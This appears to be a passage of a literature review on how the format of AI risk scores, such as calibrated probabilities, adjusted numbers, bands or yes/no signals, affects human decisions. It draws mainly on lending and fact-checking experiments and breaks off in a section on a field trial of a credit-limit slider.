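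The original design had only the first two groups, with 100 people in each. In May 2025, the researchers added the third group and a rule for excluding people based on their first-stage performance (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). The third group helps test whether personalization itself makes a difference. If personal thresholds beat the universal one only because some other format works better for everybody, the third group should do just as well without personalization. The formats may include more than yes/no signals, since the July 2025 draft contains instructions for a version with three bands, split at 50 and 70.

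A gain of 2.5 points may be hard to detect, even with the largest planned groups of 150 people with personal thresholds and 75 with the universal one. If each person made fifty decisions in the second stage, the gap between the groups would have a standard error of at least 0.9 points. With ten decisions each, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, and a real gain of 2.5 points could easily go unnoticed.

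No results from the second experiment have appeared. The registry listed it as ongoing at its last update on May 31, 2025, before its planned end date of June 14. Ruru Hoong's MIT Sloan faculty page lists a September 2025 version of the original paper but no paper on the second experiment. In a revised abstract from that autumn, Dreyfuss and Hoong describe the original experiment with loan specialists and don't mention a test of personal thresholds.

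## Experiments in which lay participants act as loan officers

A lender that shows its loan officers a number could use the model's raw output, a calibrated score, or a figure adjusted for how people read probabilities. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, compared these options using 175 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who acted as bank loan officers. Every version was a number, so the experiment doesn't test a yes/no signal.

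### Five versions of a repayment probability

Each participant judged 20 loans from a public dataset. They read about the borrower and the loan, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to approve it. Next they saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment and could change their rating. After each loan they learned whether the borrower had repaid, and they rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

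A rating of 5 earned ten cents if the borrower repaid and cost ten cents if the borrower defaulted. A rating of 1 reversed these payoffs, ratings of 4 and 2 had half the payoffs of 5 and 1, and a rating of 3 earned nothing. Because the gains and losses were equal, participants would break even on average at a 50% chance of repayment.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 35, each of which saw a different version:

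- the raw output of a neural network
- the calibrated output
- the calibrated output, adjusted for how people perceive probabilities
- the raw output with the same adjustment
- numbers like those in the calibrated and adjusted version, but paired with random outcomes

The adjustment comes from prospect theory, which also holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If *p* is the stated probability, the weight a person gives it is

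*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ).

At γ = 1 there is no distortion, and lower values mean more. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for US respondents from an international survey. At that value, people treat an 80% chance as if it were 68%. To get the reaction that an 80 deserves, the lender would have to show a higher number. No simple formula gives that number exactly, so the researchers used an approximation:

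number shown = *p*^(1/γ) / [*p*^(1/γ) + (1 − *p*)^(1/γ)]^(1/γ).

The table applies both formulas to a few scores.

| Calibrated score | Weight people would give it | Number shown after adjustment | Exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 13 | 14 |
| 50 | 46 | 56 | 56 |
| 80 | 68 | 94 | 91 |
| 90 | 79 | 100 | 97 |

Nizri and colleagues report that the approximation's average error is less than one point, but the error is about three points for high scores. Above about 91, the formula gives more than 100%, so anyone applying it to repayment scores would have to cap the result.

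The adjustment raises every score above about 39 and lowers the rest, so an applicant with a 47 appears as a 51. Someone who reads probabilities as the theory predicts will treat the 51 as a 47 and deny the loan, which is correct when the stakes are equal, but someone who takes the number at face value will approve it. The adjustment therefore helps only people with roughly the assumed distortion, and the researchers acknowledge that their value of γ didn't come from lending. It also makes the score deliberately uncalibrated, since only 80 of every 100 applicants shown as 94 repay. *Decision-aid or Controller?* proposes a similar correction for individual managers, and both corrections raise the same worry about showing people false numbers.

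### What calibration changed

To measure how closely participants followed the model, Nizri and colleagues calculated the correlation between each participant's approval ratings and the model's predictions, then averaged it within each group. The correlation was only slightly lower with the calibrated score than with the raw one. The correlation was significantly higher with the calibrated and adjusted score than with the raw, calibrated or random versions, but not significantly higher than with the adjusted raw score.

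Participants' stated trust followed a different pattern. They rated the random version lowest, and their ratings of the other four didn't differ significantly. A lender that surveyed its officers about trust could therefore miss a change in how they used the score. The results were similar in a second task, in which 150 other people used rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity.

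Calibration makes a score of 70 accurate, but it doesn't make people give that score the right weight. The experiment is a weak test of how much calibration matters, though, because the raw score's average calibration error was only 6.4 points, which calibration cut to 0.6. Someone who sees 20 loans has little chance of noticing a difference that small. Calibrating a score that was off by 30 points might have changed people's behavior much more.

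A higher correlation also doesn't mean better lending decisions. The adjusted numbers are more spread out, and if people's ratings contain random scatter, a wider spread raises the correlation even when people read the scale the same way. The group with random outcomes saw equally spread-out numbers and followed them less, but it also saw the predictions fail, which is a good reason to ignore them. A fairer comparison would stretch the calibrated scores by a similar amount without using prospect theory.

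### How a calibrated score can mislead someone who knows more

The participants in that experiment had no phone calls or interviews to draw on, but a loan officer might. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that a perfectly calibrated score can mislead even a sensible person who has such information. A calibrated score is right on average for the applicants who receive it, but that average may combine groups that the officer can tell apart.

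In this invented example, a model gives 100 applicants a score of 60 and another 100 a score of 80. The officer forms a low or high opinion of each applicant before seeing the score.

| Officer's opinion | Score of 60 | Score of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 44 of 80 repay (55%) | 8 of 20 repay (40%) |
| High | 16 of 20 repay (80%) | 72 of 80 repay (90%) |

Both scores are calibrated, since 60 of the 100 applicants who score 60 repay, as do 80 of the 100 who score 80. The officer's opinion is useful too, since 88% of the applicants she likes repay, compared with 52% of those she doubts. But among the applicants she doubts, those who score 80 repay less often than those who score 60. An applicant who scores 80 has a strong application, so she usually doubts them only when she has learned something bad that isn't in the model's data. When an applicant scores 60, her doubts often come from the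 mediocre application itself, which the score already reflects.

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should approve everyone except the doubtful applicants who score 80, which would make 144 of her 200 decisions correct. But an officer who approves a doubtful applicant with a 60 will naturally approve a similar one with an 80. If a better score never makes her less willing to approve, she can get at most 140 right, by approving everyone. A yes/no signal with a threshold of 50 wouldn't help, because all 200 applicants would get a yes.

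Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many situations have this problem. Their proposed condition, human alignment, requires the actual chance of repayment never to fall when the officer's opinion and the score each rise or stay the same. If *h* is her opinion and *b* is the score, then for any *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′,

P(repay | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(repay | *h*′, *b*′).

When the condition holds, at least one optimal policy treats higher scores as better news. If small violations remain, the loss is at most their size times a constant that depends on the stakes.

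One way to meet the condition is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score separately for each level of the officer's opinion. In the example, for applicants she doubts, a score of 80 would become 40 and a score of 60 would become 55. For applicants she likes, the same scores would become 90 and 80. She could then approve everyone at or above 50 and make 144 correct decisions. A yes/no signal based on the new scores would do equally well if she followed it.

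The lender would have to record the officer's opinion before showing her anything, and it would need enough repayment records for each combination of opinion and score. Once she started denying doubtful applicants who scored 80, the lender would stop learning whether such applicants repay. She would also have to avoid marking an applicant down again for bad news already included in the new score.

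The evidence on people is limited and doesn't come from lending. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalyzed data from four tasks, including recognizing cities in photographs and guessing incomes. People with advice did better than the model alone only in the city task, where the alignment condition almost held. The tasks differed in other ways, so alignment may not explain that result, and the researchers urge caution. In a later card game with about 100 people per group, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports that multicalibration raised its measure of utility by only about 0.02.

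### Six ways to present a default risk

Green and Chen had varied how they presented a risk prediction several years earlier. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), 732 people on Mechanical Turk each estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance of default on 40 loans from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club. The model also predicted the chance of default, so a risk of 30% corresponds to a probability score of 70.

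One group saw no prediction, and another saw the model's prediction as a percentage. A third found the percentage already filled in as the answer but could change it. A fourth made an estimate, saw the percentage, and then revised the estimate. A fifth also saw which details had raised or lowered the risk, and a sixth learned after each estimate whether the borrower had defaulted. No group saw a yes/no signal, and participants did not approve or deny loans.

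Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. A perfect estimate scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 0.757 |
| Model's percentage | 0.802 |
| Model's percentage, after making their own estimate | 0.813 |
| Model's percentage, with the outcome after each loan | 0.779 |
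| Model alone | 0.823 |

Neither filling in the percentage in advance nor explaining it made a significant difference compared with only showing it. Making participants estimate the risk first improved their final answers. This is somewhat reassuring about Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, where most specialists also wrote down an estimate before seeing the model's output. However, the participants in this study were estimating risk rather than approving loans.

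Much of the improvement may have come from learning how common default is. About 26% of the loans in the sample defaulted, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.806, slightly better than the people who saw the model's percentage for each loan. Results from the group that estimated first also support this explanation. Even the estimates they made before seeing the model's percentage for a loan scored 0.799 on average, well above the 0.757 of people who never saw the model, and these estimates improved sharply after the first loan. Seeing the model's percentages on earlier loans apparently helped people with later ones.

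People gradually learn the typical level of risk from a series of percentages, and they learn it less directly from a series of yes/no signals. Dreyfuss and Hoong told their specialists the repayment rate at the start, so the full score couldn't have had much of this advantage in their experiment. In an office where nobody knows the repayment rate, the full score might do better against a yes/no signal than it did there.

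Showing outcomes made estimates worse because people started treating the question as a yes/no guess. After the first loan, they answered 0% risk 2.8 times as often. Nizri and colleagues showed everyone the outcome after each loan, so their participants may also have moved towards extreme answers. The adjusted scores were also more extreme, which could be another reason ratings followed them more closely.

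Participants in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment couldn't reliably judge their own accuracy or the model's. Their reliance on the model rose with the quality of its predictions only when they saw an explanation. The same explanation didn't have that effect in a parallel task about criminal defendants.

### Better estimates without more approvals

People can estimate risk more accurately without making better decisions. Green and Chen (2021) tested this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, with 1,100 people doing a task about government home improvement loans. About a quarter estimated the risk of default, and the rest approved or rejected applications. Within each group, some people saw the model's prediction as a percentage and others saw no prediction. The experiment did not test a yes/no signal.

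| Measure | No prediction | Model's percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated risk of default | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Decisions matching the outcome | 72.2% | 70.5% |

Seeing the model's risk percentage made applicants seem much safer to participants, but participants didn't reject fewer of them. Green and Chen conclude that seeing the percentage also made people more cautious. They estimate that when an applicant seemed to have a 30% risk, people who hadn't seen the percentage would reject the application 8.7% of the time, and people who had seen it would reject it 18.8% of the time. In their simulation, the rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9% if the display had changed only people's estimates of risk.

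Another explanation is that people rejected whichever applicants seemed worst relative to the others. Someone who rejects roughly the bottom fifth will keep doing so even if every estimate falls by 14 points. The two explanations are hard to separate because different people made the estimates and the decisions. Green and Chen split the tasks because asking people to estimate risk first might have made them more cautious when they decided.

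The two groups also had different incentives, since people who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy and those who made loan decisions got a flat payment. The instructions described aims besides avoiding default, and the loan program was meant to support people with low incomes. A participant who approved a risky loan may have been trying to provide that support, so the drop in matching decisions doesn't show that people made worse decisions by their own standards.

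For a lender, though, the result is a reason not to judge a display by the estimates it produces. If officers already have a rough idea of how many applications they should refuse, a clearer score might change which applicants they refuse but not how many.

### Adding dollar forecasts to a recommendation

In a pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people on Prolific to decide on 12 peer-to-peer loans. Everyone saw an AI recommendation to lend or not to lend. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw how much weight the model gave each detail of the loan, and a third saw the expected return in dollars from lending and from not lending. The researchers chose the loans so that the recommendation was right on eight and wrong on four.

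People followed 62.0% of the wrong recommendations when they had no explanation, 62.5% with the model's weights and 70.9% with the dollar forecasts. The forecasts may have increased over-reliance, but the difference between the first and last figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 65.9% without an explanation and 65.5% with the forecasts. People who saw the forecasts followed more of the right recommendations, about 84% compared with 80%, which offset their extra mistakes. The balance depends on how often the model is wrong. The researchers made it wrong on a third of the loans, but measured its normal accuracy at 85%. If people behaved the same way at that accuracy, the forecasts would raise their own accuracy from about 74% to 76%. The higher over-reliance in the pilot, even if real, therefore isn't enough to reject the format.

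Most of the increase in reliance came from recommendations not to lend. People followed these recommendations 80.6% of the time when the forecast showed a loss, compared with 70.7% when there was no explanation. This fits prospect theory's account of losses, but the comparison across the three groups wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.08).

The pilot compares a yes-or-no recommendation alone with the same recommendation plus dollar forecasts. No group saw only the forecasts, so the pilot can't show what would happen if a lender replaced a number with a yes or no. The forecasts also gave a sum of money instead of a chance of repayment. An officer shown an expected loss of $800 doesn't have to work out whether a 75% chance of repayment is good enough, because the forecast already accounts for how much money is at stake.

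### What lay participants can show about loan officers

Green and Chen give two reasons to take experiments with lay participants seriously. Earlier studies found that financial professionals are also prone to loss aversion and swayed by reminders of risk, sometimes more than other people. And laypeople in similar experiments have used risk scores in ways that resemble how judges use them. But Green and Chen also cite research in which experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople did, so a format that helps Mechanical Turk workers might help loan officers less.

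Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists, working without a model, did barely better than if they had approved everyone, so professionals may not differ greatly from laypeople when an application is cut down to a few numbers. They probably differ more in what they bring from their jobs, including habits about acceptable risk, some knowledge of how often borrowers default, and sometimes information from outside the application. They may also have to explain to a supervisor why they overrode the model.

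Lay experiments can therefore show cheaply that people can misread a display, such as by treating a percentage as a yes/no guess, but not how often a particular lender's officers would make the same mistake. Giving Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan applications to two groups of laypeople, one with the score and one with the yes/no signal with a cutoff of 50, would help show whether the signal's advantage depends on lending experience.

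## Experiments on signal format in other kinds of decision

The main evidence against simplifying a score comes from research on fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people did about as well with an AI's exact estimate as with a version rounded to three values. Their model predicts that no yes/no version would do better than the exact estimate. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's lending experiment, however, specialists made more correct decisions with a yes/no signal than with the score.

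### Predicting the best display from one curve

Agarwal and colleagues start with a curve, V(*x*), which gives the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI estimate of *x*. If people who see an estimate of 70% are right 75% of the time, V(70) is 75%. A designer who knows this curve, and how often the AI gives each estimate, can predict how accurate people would be with displays that nobody has tried.

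Suppose the AI estimates 50 for half of all cases and 90 for the other half. If the display shows each case's estimate, people's accuracy is the average of V(50) and V(90). If it shows the same message for every case, people learn only that the average estimate is 70, so their accuracy is V(70). The table shows two invented curves for V.

| Estimate shown | Correct, convex curve | Correct, concave curve |
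|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 60% |
| 70 | 65% | 75% |
| 90 | 80% | 80% |

Showing the two numbers separately gives 70% correct with either curve. Merging them gives 65% with the convex (upward-bending) curve and 75% with the concave (downward-bending) curve. Merging helps only where the curve lies above a straight line between the merged estimates, and it makes no difference where the curve is straight.

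The curve for the loan officer in the earlier example, who averages the score with her own estimate, rises above such a line. Suppose she puts an applicant at 40 and knows nothing that the score doesn't reflect. At a score of 55 she denies the loan and is right 45% of the time. At 95 she approves it and is right 95% of the time, so her average is 70%. If the lender replaces both scores with their average, 75, she approves both loans and is right 75% of the time.

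The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message implies, not on its wording or the range of scores behind an average. For example, it assumes people are as accurate with an estimate of 70 as with a message that means "50 or 90, equally likely".

Many biases are compatible with this assumption, including automation neglect and a tendency to put in less effort when the AI's prediction seems certain. But the assumption usually fails when the person and the AI have some of the same information. In the extreme case where the person has exactly the same information as the AI, two messages that both imply a 50% chance can lead to different accuracy. If the message means that the AI's estimate is 50%, the person is right half the time. If it means "0% or 100%, equally likely", the person already knows which it is and is always right.

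### The fact-checking experiment

Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The researchers used about 42,000 statements, 65% of them true. The AI was GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in mid-2024, and it had no internet access. The researchers converted the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false" into calibrated estimates.

For each statement, participants saw the AI's estimate and a link to a Google search, then moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was to be true. Answers above 50% counted as "true". Participants then learned the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate estimates also raised their chance of winning $20.

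In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each checked 30 statements and always saw the AI's exact estimate. They got 73.5% right and the AI got 73.3%, but they did better than the AI when its confidence was low and worse when its confidence was high.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | People who see that estimate | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
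| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 65% | 67% | 65% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People relied too little on the AI's confident estimates. They would have done better to copy the AI whenever it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI's estimate was 50%.

If people put less effort into cases where the AI is confident, a vaguer display could in principle work better. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters worked harder and decided more accurately with a less precise AI. In the fact-checking data, the loss of effort was too small to make a vaguer display better. The estimated curve was close to convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity (p = 0.96). According to the model, it is therefore better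 to show the exact estimate for every statement that a person decides.

### What each display was worth

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, registered five policies before testing them on 2,000 new people in September 2024. Each person checked eight statements under each policy. Under two of the policies, the AI decided the clear cases and left the rest to people.

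| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, no AI estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything, three bands | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides clear cases, people get no estimate on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides clear cases, people see its estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |

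The three bands split the AI's estimates at 40% and 68%, and people saw only the average for the band (24%, 57% or 81%). This lost almost nothing because the curve is close to three straight lines, and merging estimates along a straight line loses nothing.

The bands did 0.2 points better than the exact estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to 1.2 points, so a gain as large as the one in lending is unlikely. But each person tried all five policies, and experience with one could have affected the next. When only the first policy each person met is compared, the bands led by 2.2 points, 74.3% to 72.1%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. This comparison is much less precise, but also less favorable to the exact estimate.

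The bands didn't change people's effort either. People took about 45 seconds per statement with the bands or the exact estimate, and about 48 seconds with no estimate. They reported using an outside source for 69% of statements with no estimate and 63% with the exact one.

When people saw the AI's estimate for every case, letting the AI decide the clear cases raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. When the AI already decided the clear cases, showing people its estimates for the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The estimates for those remaining cases, such as 45% or 60%, give people little information.

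Agarwal and colleagues also used the curve to assess two other remedies for under-reliance. The first exaggerates the AI's estimates, as Nizri and colleagues did with loan scores. If people kept taking the exaggerated estimates at face value, predicted accuracy would be 74.7%. Once they learned what the estimates really meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% for unexaggerated estimates.

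The second remedy is to give different people different policies. The researchers split participants in half by comprehension, accuracy, effort or overconfidence and worked out the best policy for each half. This raised predicted accuracy by half a point at most. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict a gain of 2.5 points from personal thresholds in lending.

The display would matter less with a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly with web access. If people saw its estimate and decided every case, the curve predicts that they would get 83.0% right. The best policy would have people decide 14% of the statements and the AI decide the rest, with 86.7% classified correctly overall. These predictions assume that people would respond to an estimate of 80% from the new model as they did to one from GPT-4o.

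### Why fact-checkers and loan specialists may differ

The two experiments had similar base rates and gave equal weight to both kinds of error, so neither feature explains the different results. But they compared different sets of displays, since the fact-checking experiment had no yes/no signal and the lending experiment had no three-band version. Chance may also account for part of the difference, because the size of the gain in lending was uncertain.

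#### Professionals and laypeople

Neither experiment included both professionals and laypeople, so nobody has tested directly whether this difference matters. The closest evidence comes from an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues, in which professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight, while the fact-checkers mainly gave their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

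Their estimates put the fact-checkers' weights at 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own information, and the radiologists' at 0.26 and 0.87. Correct weights would be 1 and 1 if the two sources were independent. When a decision depends only on whether a probability is above 50%, only the ratio of the weights matters in this formula. Fact-checkers gave the AI half the weight of their own information and radiologists gave it about 30%, so both groups made the same kind of mistake, to different degrees. If loan specialists resemble radiologists, they have more to gain from a correction than if they resemble fact-checkers. The cause differs, since fact-checkers mainly overweighted their own information and radiologists mainly underweighted the AI, but that wouldn't by itself favor a different display.

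#### What people knew that the AI didn't

The loan specialists' opinions added nothing to the score, whereas the fact-checkers could look things up and had information that overlapped little with the AI's. The correlation between the AI's estimates and people's unaided estimates was only 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones. A fact-checker who disagreed with the AI therefore often had a good reason.

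No experiment has varied this overlap while comparing displays. But Agarwal and colleagues used their data to estimate which display would make people agree with the AI most often, which is a sensible aim when people have nothing to add. It was a two-category signal split just above 50%. This is consistent with the lending result and suggests that the same people could need different displays depending on what they know.

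The calculation supports the explanation only loosely, though, because it counts all disagreements equally, and overriding the AI reduces expected accuracy far more at an estimate of 95% than at 55%. A two-category signal could increase overall agreement but lower accuracy if it made people follow the AI more often at 55% and less often at 95%. To test the explanation properly, researchers could let one group of fact-checkers search the web, bar another group from searching, and show half of each group a yes/no signal.

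When people and an AI use the same evidence, people could also count it twice, an error called correlation neglect that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models. Loan specialists could have made this error with any figure on the application, because the model had already used them all.

#### Whether wording matters

The fact-checking experiment tested only half of the assumption behind the curve, namely that the average alone matters. The results were close to the predictions. People who saw the three-band version's 24% and 81% got about 73% and 78% right, compared with predictions of 73% and 79%. The clearest miss was for people with no AI estimate, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. Statements that were easy for the AI were probably also a little easier for people, which is a mild form of overlap.

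Every message in the experiment was a percentage. Agarwal and colleagues chose this format to avoid effects of wording, so the experiment didn't test whether wording matters. In lending, the message began with "Yes" or "No", and specialists may have responded to the word as well as to the probability it implied. Nobody has compared "Yes, above 50" with a message that gives the average repayment rate for the same applicants.

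### Recommendations and the evidence people require

A recommendation in words might change how much evidence people demand before they say yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested this with 290 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some sets contained words that hinted at a theme that wasn't there. Participants did ten sets with feedback and ten without. The AI's answers, which GPT-4 had generated in advance, were right 70% of the time.

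The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to say yes. Let *H* be the share of real themes that a person finds and *F* the share of absent themes that they wrongly report. Then

ability: *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *Z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A threshold of zero favors neither answer. A positive one means that the person needs strong evidence to say yes.

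| What participants had | Threshold, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation, explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 |

All three groups that saw recommendations needed significantly less evidence to say yes than people without AI. The group with tools but no recommendation didn't differ significantly from people without AI. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift. People with only the recommendation were the fastest, at 29 seconds per set, and those with only the tools were the slowest, at 49 seconds.

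The reported baseline threshold was 1.16. A person with that threshold and an assumed ability of 1 finds about 25 of every 100 real themes and wrongly reports about 5 of every 100 absent ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.19 raises these figures to about 32 and 7. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but people who miss three-quarters of real themes may already be too strict. If themes were present in about half the sets, the lower threshold would reduce total mistakes.

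The shift may also occur because people are simply following the advice. If an AI answers "present" more often than unaided people do, anyone who follows it will answer yes more often, even if their own standard of evidence doesn't change. Comparing people's thresholds after a yes recommendation with their thresholds after a no would help separate the two explanations.

Participants who knew more about this kind of task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were similar overall. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift. That conclusion requires comparing how far recommendations moved people with more and less knowledge, and they report no such comparison. The "experts" were also members of the public, not professionals.

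In lending, the effect of such a shift would depend on what "yes" means. If officers need less evidence to say that an applicant will repay, false approvals rise and false denials fall. If their task is to flag likely defaulters, the same shift has the opposite effect. Participants never saw a probability by itself, so the experiment can't establish whether one would have moved their thresholds less than a recommendation did.

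### Relying at the wrong rate or on the wrong cases

To put numbers on reliance loss and discrimination loss, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the details of the case, and then chooses between the two answers. Four payoffs are needed:

- *R* is the ideal decision-maker's payoff.
- *R*₀ is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
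- *B* is the payoff that the real person achieves.
- *R*ᵐ is the best payoff available to someone who follows the AI as often as the real person does, but on the right cases.

The losses are then

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀).

In the earlier example of 100 disagreements between an officer and a model, the best policy gets 80 right and always following the model gets 70, so the denominator is 10. An officer who always follows the model has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. An officer who overrides the model on 20 random cases gets 62 right. She overrides it as often as she should, so her reliance loss is zero, but her discrimination loss is 1.8. When the two losses add up to more than 1, as hers do, always following one side would get more cases right.

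Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI. The original researchers had suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. People did follow the AI too often, but most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions, so following it less often would have helped little by itself.

In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, stating the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting parts of the text, but a similar reliance loss. The AI was so much better than people at this task that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from people's opinions.

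The ideal payoff is hard to estimate when every case is different. In their main calculations, Guo and colleagues assume that the ideal decision-maker already knows how each case will turn out, which overstates what anyone could achieve. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases, but the exact size of a loss depends on whether cases are grouped.

#### Pretrial risk, as a probability and as a decision

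In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton, online participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, giving both a probability and a yes/no answer. They saw each defendant's demographic details, current charge and criminal history. Some saw the AI's assessment from the start, while others saw it only after making their own prediction, which they then revised.

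People gave better probability estimates with the AI's help than without it, but their yes/no answers were about as good either way. The advice apparently improved their beliefs but not their decisions. This resembles Green and Chen's finding that a risk percentage changed laypeople's estimates of default without making their loan decisions more accurate.

In the original study, accuracy did not clearly differ between people who predicted first and people who saw the AI's assessment immediately. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, meaning that they followed the AI at a more suitable rate but were no better at choosing when to follow it.

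The probability and the yes/no answer were two ways for participants to respond, not two displays of the AI's advice, so the experiment can't show which display is better. It does point to another difference between the fact-checking and lending studies. In fact-checking, the computer turned each person's slider position into a true or false answer, so nobody could estimate 60% and then answer "false". Loan specialists chose "approve" or "deny" themselves. If a yes/no signal helps people turn a belief into a decision, the fact-checking experiment couldn't have detected that benefit. The benefit is unlikely to explain the whole lending result, because most specialists switched from deny to approve at about 50%.

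### Applying the curve to lending

The fact-checking percentages don't transfer to lending, but a lender could plot its own version of the curve. Because a lender cares more about profit than the number of correct decisions, it would plot the average profit per applicant at each score, counting denials as zero. It needs outcomes only for the loans it approved, so it doesn't have to guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

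In an example with invented figures, a lender gains 10 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default, and its officers see the exact score.

| Score | Approved, per 100 applicants | Repaid | Defaulted | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 42 | 8 | −0.6 |
| 85 | 60 | 52 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 90 | 80 | 74 | 6 | 3.8 |

With equal numbers of applicants at 80 and 90, the lender earns an average of 1.6 per applicant by showing the scores. Merging them is predicted to earn only 0.4, the profit at 85 on the curve, so this lender should keep them separate. Another lender's officers might produce a curve that bends the other way.

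The prediction is less reliable in lending than in fact-checking, because officers and models usually read much of the same application. When a message merges several scores, an officer reading a strong application can guess that the score is nearer 90 than 80. The curve will probably understate how well she does with the simpler display, just as it understated the accuracy of fact-checkers who had no estimate. A lender whose curve slightly favors the exact score would still need to test both displays before ruling out the yes/no signal.

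## Field evidence from working lenders

Field studies of working lenders have examined how freely lenders can depart from a model's recommendation, what they see alongside it, and how their employers reward them. None compares a yes/no signal with a probability score, so although the studies involved real credit, they offer only indirect evidence about format.

### A slider for adjusting the model's credit limit

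In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran a randomized trial with 428 companies that lend to other businesses by delivering goods first and collecting payment later. The companies charge no interest, so their main lending decision is how much each customer may owe.

All 428 used Credit2B, a platform that scores customers from 0 to 100 based on their probability of paying on time. It also recommends a credit limit for each customer, starting from the most the supplier could tolerate the customer owing and reducing that amount as the score falls.

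Before the trial, lenders saw the recommended limit as a single figure they couldn't change on the screen. On November 30, 2018, about half of them, chosen at random, got a slider set to the model's figure. They could move it left, towards "Conservative", or right, towards "Aggressive", and were instructed to do so if they had private information about the customer. The other lenders saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

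The trial varied how much discretion lenders had but not the information they received. Most lenders used a Credit2B report to document their approvals, and some employers limited how far staff could depart from it or required a senior manager's consent. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report itself, so lenders could use the report to document the new credit limit. The slider therefore seems to have made it easier to depart from a recommendation.

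#### How lenders used it

The platform didn't save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues inferred them from the gap between what each customer owed and the recommended limit. They assumed that customers borrow all they can when credit is free. The gap averaged 62% across the data. After the release, it grew by 18% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it.

Costello and colleagues also report that 99% of the lenders with the slider increased their average gap by more than 20% in the first month, which is surprisingly uniform for an optional feature. A customer's balance also changes when it orders more or less, so the gap is an imperfect measure of who moved the slider. Random assignment makes the difference between the two groups more reliable than the 99% figure.

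Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, which moved credit from the safest customers to those with lower scores without increasing total lending. They made the largest adjustments for private companies with little public information and for companies that several lenders were competing to supply.

#### What happened to the loans

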